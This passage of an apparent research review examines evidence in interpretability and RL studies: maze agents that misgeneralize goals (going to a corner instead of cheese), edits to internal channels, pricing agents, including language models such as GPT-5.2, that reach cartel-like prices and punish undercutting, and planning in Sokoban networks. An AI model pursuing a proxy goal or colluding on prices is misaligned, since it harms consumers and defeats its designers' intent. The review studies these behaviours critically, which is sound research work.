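However, 2% is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese usually lay in the top-left corner, it had to be elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes before ordinary training produced agents that went for it. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. They also point out that Langosco and colleagues tried no shares between 0 and 2%.

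They argue theoretically that a small share may not be enough. Suppose the return in each maze is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is outside the corner in a share α of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this agent, though the argument doesn't show that it will.

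Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy that chooses training mazes by regret:

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so this method keeps returning to mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the mazes were of this kind. A regret-based method can still fail if such mazes never come up and it cannot create them, or if it estimates the best possible return badly.

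The third task showed the second problem. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. In the original experiment by Langosco and colleagues, training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It occasionally even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Keys had been the scarce item in training, but they had never coincided perfectly with reward.

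### Predicting the choice between cheese and corner

Langosco and colleagues had also trained 15 maze agents with cheese in an area at the top-right corner. The area ranged from one square to 15 by 15 squares, depending on the agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the agent trained with a 5-by-5 area. When the cheese could be anywhere, this agent went to it in some mazes and headed for the corner in others. Because its choice varied, researchers could use statistics to find out what the choice depended on.

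Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023), in *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*, ran the agent in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. To do better, they fitted logistic regressions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

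Here p is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, and the d's are distances in the maze. A negative weight means that the agent reaches the cheese less often when that distance is longer. They measured distances both in a straight line and in steps along the path. Six distances beat the baseline on their own:

| Distance | Accuracy on its own | Weight with all six together |
|---|---|---|
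| Cheese to corner area, straight line | 77.5% | 0.282 |
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.523* |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% | −1.200 |
| Cheese to corner area, steps | 73.5% | −0.003 |
| Cheese to corner square, steps | 73.2% | 1.142 |

*Mini and colleagues print this weight without the minus sign, but their text also says that its sign was stable.

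Each distance had a negative weight on its own, but with all six together, two weights turned positive and one fell almost to zero. The first two distances are nearly equal, and the other five distances together predict about 99% of the variation in either of them. Giving these two distances weights of 0.282 and −2.522 therefore produces almost the same predictions as weights of −1 and −1.24, and only the sum of the two weights is informative. The positive weights therefore don't mean that the agent prefers cheese far from the corner area.

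Used alone, neither form of the distance from the decision square to the corner predicted the agent's choice better than the baseline. After watching videos, Grietzer and Turner had expected the agent to go for the cheese more often when the mouse was near the corner, but the regressions did not support this.

Three distances kept their negative weights: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. Together they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for all six. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it only to about 82%.

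The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the least certain predictor of the three. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, Grietzer and Turner found that leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues fitted the three distances for 13 of the agents. The other two distances had negative weights for every agent, but the straight-line distance had a weight of zero for three agents and a positive weight for another. This matters because an agent that only minimizes time should respond to the number of steps, not to how close the cheese looks through a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, but their evidence for this is weak.

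Even a stable regression weight can have an uninteresting cause. If an agent makes the right move with probability 0.95 at every step, it completes a path of 5 steps 77% of the time and a path of 20 steps only 36% of the time, even if its tendency to pursue the cheese doesn't depend on path length. Grietzer and Turner therefore edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. They looked only at the probability that the first move was towards the cheese, and it reliably fell. They report no counts, but such an intervention is much better evidence than the regression that the number of steps affects the choice. They found similar results for the distance from cheese to corner. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance to the cheese were harder to make, and the results were mixed.

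### Editing the cheese channels

Mini and colleagues also looked for parts of the network that track the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, a layer outputs 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. By eye, they picked out 11 channels that were active where the cheese was.

To test these channels, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from another maze. If the channels only mark the position of the cheese, the replacement should change the agent's move only when the cheese is in a different position in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the position differed and in 11% when it was the same. The channels therefore affect the choice largely through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

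The result of a control comparison is consistent with this but less favourable. Averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes, the replacement changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. As expected, the cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese channels, but more than two thirds of their effect remained when the position was the same.

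The most striking edit changed a single number out of 32,768. Mini and colleagues set one point in channel 55 to 5.5, and the agent often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked across a maze, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where the p's are the probabilities of the n moves on the shortest path to the target. For three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are not success rates. An agent with a score of 0.647 on a path of ten moves would make all ten without a wrong or wasted move only about 1% of the time.

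Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the path to the top-right corner.

In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. When they removed this difference from the network's activity as the agent moved through the maze, the agent was much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were invisible. Adding the difference a second time did not make the agent pursue the cheese more.

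Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. The results are equally consistent with the channels only carrying the cheese's location to the rest of the network. If the channels also set how strongly the network favors the cheese over the corner, doubling the difference should have made the agent choose the cheese more often. The regression and the hand-edited mazes identify conditions under which the agent chooses the cheese, and the channel edits identify part of what it uses to find the cheese. None of these results explains how the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

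A probe would have been even less informative. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024), probes on a different maze agent detected cheese at one particular position with about 99% accuracy, but this was true from the first layer onwards because the cheese is visible in the picture.

### Choosing between objects

Two features of one object, such as its colour and shape, can also coincide in training, as the cheese and the corner did. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 mazes, so it followed colour more than shape.

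Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to fetch one object, such as a red cross, or first one object and then another. Then they offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. Training had never required a choice between two objects, so the choices could have been erratic. To find out, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

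P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although this doesn't show that their networks compute anything like a score.

In these experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the line and the gem. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest.

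An agent's preferences also depended on its earlier training. When the first stage rewarded one object and the second rewarded only another, agents still favoured features of the first object after both stages. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value and the second object's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young built a model with few adjustable parameters that predicts an agent's choices from the sequence of objects it was trained on. Someone who tracked reward only during the second stage, even in detail, would lack the information needed for this prediction.

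## Pricing algorithms: do high prices show that the agents punish undercutting?

An agent that sets prices may compete with another agent that is also learning, so the reward for a price depends on what the other agent charges and can change as that agent learns. In simulated markets, pairs of such agents often settle on high prices. The same high prices could arise because each agent has learned that its rival would respond to a price cut with a cut of its own, or because neither has discovered that a cut would be profitable.

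### Profit between competition and monopoly

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms with similar products that set their prices at the same time in every period. A firm sells

sales = A / (A + B + 1), where A = e^(4 × (2 − own price)) and B = e^(4 × (2 − rival's price))

Each unit costs 1 to produce, so the firm's profit is (price − 1) × sales. If each firm charges the best price given the other's price, both charge 1.473 and earn 0.223 per period. Economists call this the Nash equilibrium, and it serves as the competitive benchmark. The firms' joint profit is highest when both charge 1.925, as a monopolist would, and earn 0.3375 each. The measure of success is

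profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose both agents settle on a price of 1.78. Each sells 0.414 units and earns 0.78 × 0.414 = 0.323, so the profit gain is (0.323 − 0.223) / (0.3375 − 0.223), or about 87%. Some researchers apply the same formula to prices instead of profits. This price index is lower here, at 68%, because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

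At these prices, either firm could raise its profit for one period from 0.323 to 0.355 by cutting its price to 1.62. The profit gain doesn't explain why neither firm cuts its price. Economists call this collusion only if the firms follow a reward-punishment scheme, in which they keep prices high as long as everyone does and respond to a cut in a way that makes it unprofitable. "Punishment" refers to the effect of the response and implies no motive. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study in which Q-learning agents that had no memory and gave no weight to future profit kept prices even higher than agents that had memory and did give weight to future profit. Agents without memory cannot punish a price cut, so their high prices must have had another cause.

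### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues gave their agents a memory of one period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 (15 × 15) possible pairs of previous prices, and each agent stored a value for every price it could charge after each pair. The agents chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. A session ended when neither agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. Over 1,000 sessions with the main settings, the average profit gain was 85%, and it stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied the speed of learning and the amount of exploration.

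In one control experiment, the agents had no memory, which made punishment impossible, and they earned little more than the competitive profit. In another, the agents had memory but gave little weight to the future (a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95), which made punishment pointless. Their profit gain was 16%, of which up to 12 percentage points could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next available one. High profits therefore depended on memory and patience, as expected if punishment sustains them, but memory and patience could also raise prices in some other way.

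Once prices have settled, no agent undercuts, so even a complete record of play doesn't show how a rival would respond to a price cut. In their main test, Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one of the trained agents to charge, for one period, the price that would maximise its immediate profit. The rival then chose its price from its own table, and the agent that had cut its price did the same from the next period.

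When both agents had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own price to about 1.54 on average, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. A cut to 1.62 earns the agent an extra 0.032 in the first period. If both firms then charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, which is 0.073 less than at 1.78, so one period of low prices more than cancels the extra profit. In over 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the agent's total discounted profit. These results are much stronger evidence of punishment than the profit gain is, because they show that the rival responds to the cut and that its response makes the cut unprofitable.

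The researchers also varied the size of the cut, which helps to rule out that the rival was only maximising its current profit. Such a rival would also lower its price after a cut, but by the sales formula it would charge 1.46 if the other firm charged 1.43, and 1.59 if the other firm charged 1.74. The agents instead lowered their prices to about 1.54 after both cuts. After small cuts, both agents charged less than the price the experimenters had imposed. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting would be hard to explain if prices were mechanically returning to a resting point.

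They also report a correlation of 0.76 between the harshness of punishment and profit gain across learning settings. This adds little to the evidence from the forced price cut, since settings that allow more thorough learning could increase both punishment and profit gain.

### The forced price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars also follow when an agent raises its price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the tests of price cuts and price rises on 1,024 newly trained pairs of agents in the market of Calvano and colleagues. After one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs. After one agent was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival still lowered its own price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to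 1.51. Yet if one firm raises its price from 1.78 to 1.925 and its rival stays at 1.78, the rival's profit increases from 0.323 to 0.395.

The forced price cut showed which agents respond to their rival and which ignore it. But the experimenters had only ever cut prices, so they could not tell whether an agent was responding specifically to cheating or would have responded to any change.

In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that this is still collusion, because grim trigger, a well-known collusive strategy, punishes price rises too. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a version for agents with a memory of one period, in which each agent charges the collusive price if everyone charged it in the previous period, and the competitive price otherwise. The paper proves that Q-learning agents arrive at this rule under certain conditions. An agent that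 follows the rule responds to a price cut and a price rise in the same way, and the threat of that response still makes cuts unprofitable. The reply is right about the definition of collusion, and Epivent and Lambin themselves call the behaviour "admissible in equilibrium". But Calvano and colleagues find it puzzling that agents should learn by trial and error to punish higher prices.

Epivent and Lambin also found that agents sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalise departures from them. The response may therefore maintain whatever prices a pair of agents has reached, whether or not they are profitable.

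Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer an explanation for why prices return after a disturbance. When learning is off, each pair of previous prices leads to exactly one next pair, so the experimenters can follow all 225 starting price pairs to the end. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents (89%), every starting point led to the same final price or cycle of prices. Prices set by these agents return after any disturbance, so the return cannot be evidence that the agents detected cheating. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure in 2020, 92% of sessions, but took it to mean that the agents had learned to restart cooperation, which also fits the data.

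Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested pairs of untrained lookup tables filled with random values. After a forced price cut, these pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs. The untrained pairs took 14 steps on average, instead of 5. A return to earlier prices is therefore weak evidence of a learned scheme. Overshooting is not much stronger evidence, because a lookup table can lead back to those prices by any route, including one through very low prices. The loss of profit after a cut remains the best evidence for punishment, and it would be useful to know how often a cut loses money against random tables.

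### High prices without punishment

Other studies test whether high prices can arise without punishment. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated two firms with identical products, a cost of 2 per unit and customers who pay up to 10. All customers buy from the cheaper firm. The agents gave no weight to future profit, so the threat of a later price war could not influence them. They still settled on prices far above cost.

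The reason is how the agents updated their values. Suppose both charge 7 and share one unit of demand, so each earns 2.5. Charging 6.9 would win the whole market and earn 4.9. But if an agent has tried 6.9 only in periods when its rival charged less, it earned nothing and stored a low value for that price. It then has no reason to try 6.9 again, so it never corrects the low value. When Asker and colleagues had agents calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price and update all values at once, prices quickly fell to just above 2.

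Asker and colleagues also studied agents that remember past prices and take future profit into account. When these agents updated all their values at once, prices were lower than before but still above the competitive level. They show that the threat of lower future profit is one cause of these high prices, but a comparison with agents that had no memory indicated that a significant part of the price increase was unrelated to punishment.

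Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar diagnosis for agents that operate batteries, attributing their seemingly collusive behaviour to imperfect exploration. The agents bought and sold a storable good and observed only past market prices and their own payoffs, so they had no direct information about which agent had deviated.

In their reply, Calvano and colleagues distinguish genuine collusion, in which agents expect to lose by undercutting, from spurious collusion, in which they miss an opportunity to earn more. They attribute the high prices in Asker and colleagues' work to the agents' starting values, which were so high that each price an agent tried turned out worse than it had estimated. The agent then moved on to another price, and so explored without making random choices. Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cost of 1 and a monopoly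 price of 2, running 1,000 simulations for each setting. With high starting values, agents without memory again converged to high prices. With neutral starting values and random exploration, they nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents with memory that hardly valued the future showed the same contrast, and prices under random exploration rose only when the agents became more patient.

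This control is good evidence against the claim that faulty exploration explains the 2020 results, because the same kind of agent prices competitively when punishment cannot work. Asker and colleagues had found that random exploration helped only to a limited extent, but they combined it with high starting values and stopped it after twice the time the agents normally took to settle. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, prices came closer to cost as random exploration got more weight. Still, the control shows only that high prices require memory and patience, not what the agents do with their memory.

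*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes another use of memory. Its agents could learn schemes that did not depend on the rival's prices. High prices were stable because an agent that cut its price then punished itself. An agent without access to its rival's prices cannot punish the rival for undercutting, just as the indexing agents could not compute selectivity without the input they lacked, but prices can still stay high.

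In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) found that patient Q-learning agents that could observe demand charged the same high price whether demand was strong or weak. Ye attributes this to collusive strategies. A constant price tests that interpretation less directly than forcing an agent to cut its price does, because agents that have stopped exploring might also leave their prices unchanged.

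### Single cuts and better plans

The forced cut lasts one period, and then the agent returns to its learned prices. A firm that wanted to exploit its rival could use a better plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore kept one agent's table fixed and calculated the best possible plan against it. With the table fixed, the market is an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, which a computer can solve exactly.

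The learned responses made a single price cut unprofitable in 92% of their pairs, much as in the original study. But the best plan for deviating earned 17.5% more on average than the agent's normal play, and at least one agent could improve in all but 1 of the 1,024 pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the profitable deviations.

This conflicts with the 2020 results. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions each agent's play was a best response to the other's, at least after the prices that occurred, and that the agents lost only 0.2% on average by playing imperfectly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this check covered only a single change of price followed by normal play. Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the optimal strategy, so the results may instead differ because of how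 the agents were trained. Most of the newer agents trained for a fixed 2 million periods with regular restarts. Five pairs trained with the original stopping rule could still gain 10.4% on average, but five pairs are too few to establish whether training explains the difference.

A price cut can trigger a price war and then a return to the earlier prices even when a single cut is profitable. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), this pattern appeared in about 20% of the simulations with profitable deviations. The punishment in these simulations was too weak to deter the cut and did not get stronger with more learning.

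Further tests paired the agents with new partners. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues rematched agents from different sessions and let them keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched agents with learning turned off, and the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. They also paired each agent with a programmed opponent that followed grim trigger and started at the high price, and 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods. These agents had evidently not learned a general rule of cooperating with anyone who would punish them. But the tests provide little evidence about the original pairs, because an agent's response to a price cut may be effective against its original partner even if it doesn't work on anyone else.

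In simpler markets, researchers can read an agent's whole decision rule. The most successful agents in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) learned "win-stay lose-shift", a strategy known from the prisoner's dilemma. With only two prices, an agent using this strategy charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) similarly describes a learned rule that punishes a deviation for one period.

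With so few cases, we can check directly whether the rule makes undercutting unprofitable. Take 1.78 and 1.54 as the two prices in the sales formula above. A firm that cooperates earns 0.323 in every period. A firm that cuts its price once earns 0.350, then 0.250, and then 0.323 again. A firm that always charges the low price alternates between 0.350 and 0.250, an average of 0.300. Both kinds of undercutting earn less than cooperating, so an agent with this rule does punish undercutting. With 15 prices, there are far too many pairs of strategies to check them all this way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies which are neither equilibria nor reward-punishment schemes can also produce the familiar response to a forced cut, and concluded that a systematic test would have to include every possible deviation.

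### Language models that set prices

Researchers have since put language models in the same kind of market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) says that Fish and colleagues asked whether the models reason about price wars and whether their prices follow competitors' past prices as they would under a reward-punishment scheme. Both kinds of evidence come from ordinary play, in which the researchers did not force any agent to cut its price.

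Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, adapted the forced-cut test to models whose answers are partly random. They copy a running market, including the random numbers for all later periods, force one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compare the rival's behaviour with that in the original. Their benchmark is a firm that only maximises current profit, which would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the cut. Q-learning agents in the market of Calvano and colleagues lowered their price by 1.3 times the cut, and the cut lost money, so by this test they do punish undercutting.

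In a simulated trading market, the same type of algorithm reached an index of 86%, where 0% is the competitive outcome and 100% is a cartel. But when one agent deviated, it profited and its rival did not respond. Random price movements had made aggressive trades look bad, so the agents had stopped trying them. A high index therefore accompanied punishment in the other market but a learning error in this one.

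Tran and Yu then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning against two programmed rivals. One rival copied the model's last price, and the other often undercut it. After training, they let each model play against a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10%:

| Rival during training | Price index | Profit relative to competition | Response per unit of the cut | Gain from the cut* |
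|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the last price | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Often undercut | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

*In units of one period's competitive profit.

Both models charged about twice the cost and earned about the same. The model trained against the copying rival had learned not to cut its own price, but it did not respond when a rival cut its price. The model trained against the undercutting rival had learned to match cuts. Statistics from ordinary play could not distinguish the two models, because prices hardly ever changed and a regression on the rival's past price had almost no variation to fit.

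The result for the matching model comes from one training run. In nine such runs, copies of the model made a 10% cut unprofitable in four, two of them only narrowly. Whether a cut was profitable also depended on its size, which a test of only one size would have missed. In the reruns in which Tran and Yu tried several sizes, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them, because the starting price was above the monopoly level, while cuts of 20% lost money.

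Where prices do vary, the regression can mislead. Fish and colleagues treated a positive coefficient on the rival's past prices as evidence of punishment, but a firm that considers only its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does. When Tran and Yu instructed gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to consider only its current profit, its prices still followed the rival's past prices with a coefficient of 0.21.

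Among the pricing models given no special training or instruction to punish, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 clearly punished undercutting. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, while a firm maximising current profit would have cut its price by only 37% as much. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

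## Sokoban and chess: readings of planning that were tested by intervention

Forcing an agent to cut its price shows how its rival responds, but not what happens inside either agent. In chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers studying planning found activity inside an agent's network that predicts its later moves, then changed that activity to see whether the agent would move differently.

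A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a successful Sokoban agent plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

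Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban agent with no built-in search or model of the game. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 grid. Before each move, the agent runs through all three layers three times, in rounds called ticks, and it carries its activity over to the next move. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels. It also solved more of the harder levels when the experimenters made it stand still for a few steps first. An agent that plans would benefit from the extra time, but Bush and colleagues point out that complex learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

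### A plan laid out on the grid

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store a plan square by square, and they defined two concepts to probe for. The first is the direction the agent will next push a box off a given square: up, down, left, right or never. The second is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, with the same five labels. If the agent is about to push a box two squares to the right, the box's square and the square to its right both have the label "right" for the first concept. Both concepts describe the agent's future behaviour, so researchers can only assign the labels after the episode ends.

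For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe that receives only the 32 numbers for one square. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. They therefore calculated a separate score for each label and averaged the five:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision and recall describe the probe's answers for one label, such as "left". For box pushes, the average at the second layer was 0.93. A probe that received the contents of the square instead of the network's activity scored 0.25, but this baseline is easy to beat because one square doesn't show where the walls around it are. When both probes received a 3-by-3 patch, the one reading the network's activity scored 0.95 and the one reading the board scored 0.52. A linear probe can therefore get much more information about future pushes from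 the network's activity than from the nearby board.

They also tested whether the network instead stores a list of its next actions. Probes that received a whole layer's activations and predicted the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that received the board. This is evidence against such a list, at least one that a linear probe could read.

### Thinking time and training

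When Bush and colleagues decoded the plan tick by tick, they saw paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until the paths met. In some levels, the plan began as a short path that would not work and then changed to a longer one that would. These are selected examples from handmade levels, and they are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. In similar examples, the experimenters added a wall across the planned route, and the decoded plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

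A more systematic test used levels in which a box and a target lie at the far end of a corridor. Another box stands next to a target at the entrance, and pushing it onto that target looks attractive but permanently blocks the corridor. If the network extends its plan backward from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

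Bush and colleagues then tracked the concepts through training. They saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million, and measured how well new probes could decode the concepts and how many more of 1,000 levels the agent solved when it had five extra steps to think. The two measures rose together, which they took to imply that the agent benefits reliably from thinking time only once the concepts are well formed. But any two measures that improve during training will rise together. A second comparison is also a correlation, but it is more specific because it concerns what the network does with the extra time. The checkpoints that solved more levels with extra time were also those whose decoded plans became more accurate during that time.

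### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the decoded plan guides the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it can push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without interference, it takes the short one. The edit uses the weights that the probe learned for a label:

new activity at a square = old activity + probe's weights for the label

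The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

| Layer edited | Long path for the agent | Random control | Long route for the box | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
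| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's directions worked much better than random ones, so the activity affects what the agent does. However, results for the random controls varied widely. For the agent's path at the third layer, the five sets of random weights averaged 27.8% success with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Only two routes are available, so an edit may succeed merely by spoiling the short one. The best evidence in the table is the box result for the third layer, where random edits hardly ever worked.

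Another experiment is harder to explain as spoiling. Bush and colleagues used 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without extra time. They edited only the square at the corridor's entrance, adding the weights for the agent stepping onto that square on its way in. At the second layer, this edit often made the agent push the nearby box out of the way and solve the level. The edit did not specify where to push the box, so the rest of the network must have adjusted the push to fit the planned step.

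When Bush and colleagues made the edits too strong, success rates fell, which they attribute to activity the network doesn't normally produce. Moderate edits may also create unusual states. A successful edit therefore shows how the network can respond to such activity, but we have to infer that it responds the same way during ordinary play.

### How the network extends a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how a network of the same design builds its plans. They inspected all 96 of its channels, each of which holds one number per square, and could read much of the plan without a probe. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box down from there. They classed 59 channels as path channels and the other 37 as non-path channels.

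To check this division, they erased what one group of channels at a time had carried over from the previous step, and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, they also tried erasing a random 37 of them, which lowered the share by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the long-term information about the plan.

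Paths grow through the connections between these channels. In each pass, the number at a square depends on the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. For pushes to the right, some connections copy activity one square to the right, which extends a path forward from a box, while others copy it one square to the left, which extends a path backward from a target. Walls produce negative numbers. When a path runs into a wall, the same connections spread these numbers back along the path, so it fades and another can replace it. Where two directions compete for one square, the channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

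Taufeeque and colleagues tested the role of the negative numbers using cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. Making that number positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% for channels that hold nearer moves. They suggest that negative numbers in the channels for nearer moves also have other functions, such as choosing between directions.

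Taufeeque and colleagues also compared their channels with the probes from earlier work. On 10,000 moves, they edited the network to make the agent take a different action. Editing the channels for the agent's own path worked in 53.2% of cases, and editing along the probe's direction worked in 20.7%. For box paths, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within their margins of error. They conclude that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That is a fair criticism of the probe for the agent's path, but the box probe seems to have found mostly the right channels.

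Like Bush and colleagues, they looked at when this machinery appeared during training. They took the average strength of the connections from each direction's channels to themselves ("self") and to those of other directions ("cross"), and calculated

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This measure jumped from −1 to +1 within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps, which the paper describes as a rapid transition. But it equals +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, so strengths of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same result as the final strengths of about 0.5 and −0.2. The jump shows when the signs changed, but the strengths kept growing long afterwards.

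### Does the agent compare path lengths?

Every step in Sokoban slightly reduces the reward, so the shorter of two routes to the same target is worth more. The agent usually takes the shorter route, but its connections suggest that it does so without comparing their lengths. A path grows by one square per pass, so the shorter path usually connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the other.

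Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with a 13-square path and a 7-square path. They initialized the network's activity with both paths, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both paths, and the agent took the longer one. They attribute this choice to the connections that extend a path straight ahead, which had made the longer path's activity stronger when it arrived. When they left out three squares of the longer path and two of the shorter, the agent took the shorter one.

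In this level, the agent therefore chose between paths based on which was completed first, or more strongly, and not on their length. In ordinary levels, the two explanations predict nearly the same choices. The test covers only one level, and the experimenters had to write a starting state that the network would be unlikely to reach by itself. Still, they derived the prediction from the connections beforehand, and it contradicted the obvious reading of the agent's behaviour. Path length may still affect the value estimate. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably calculates that estimate by counting active squares in the path channels, but they did not test this.

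They found similar channels and connections in four more networks that differed only in their random starting point. Their account doesn't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

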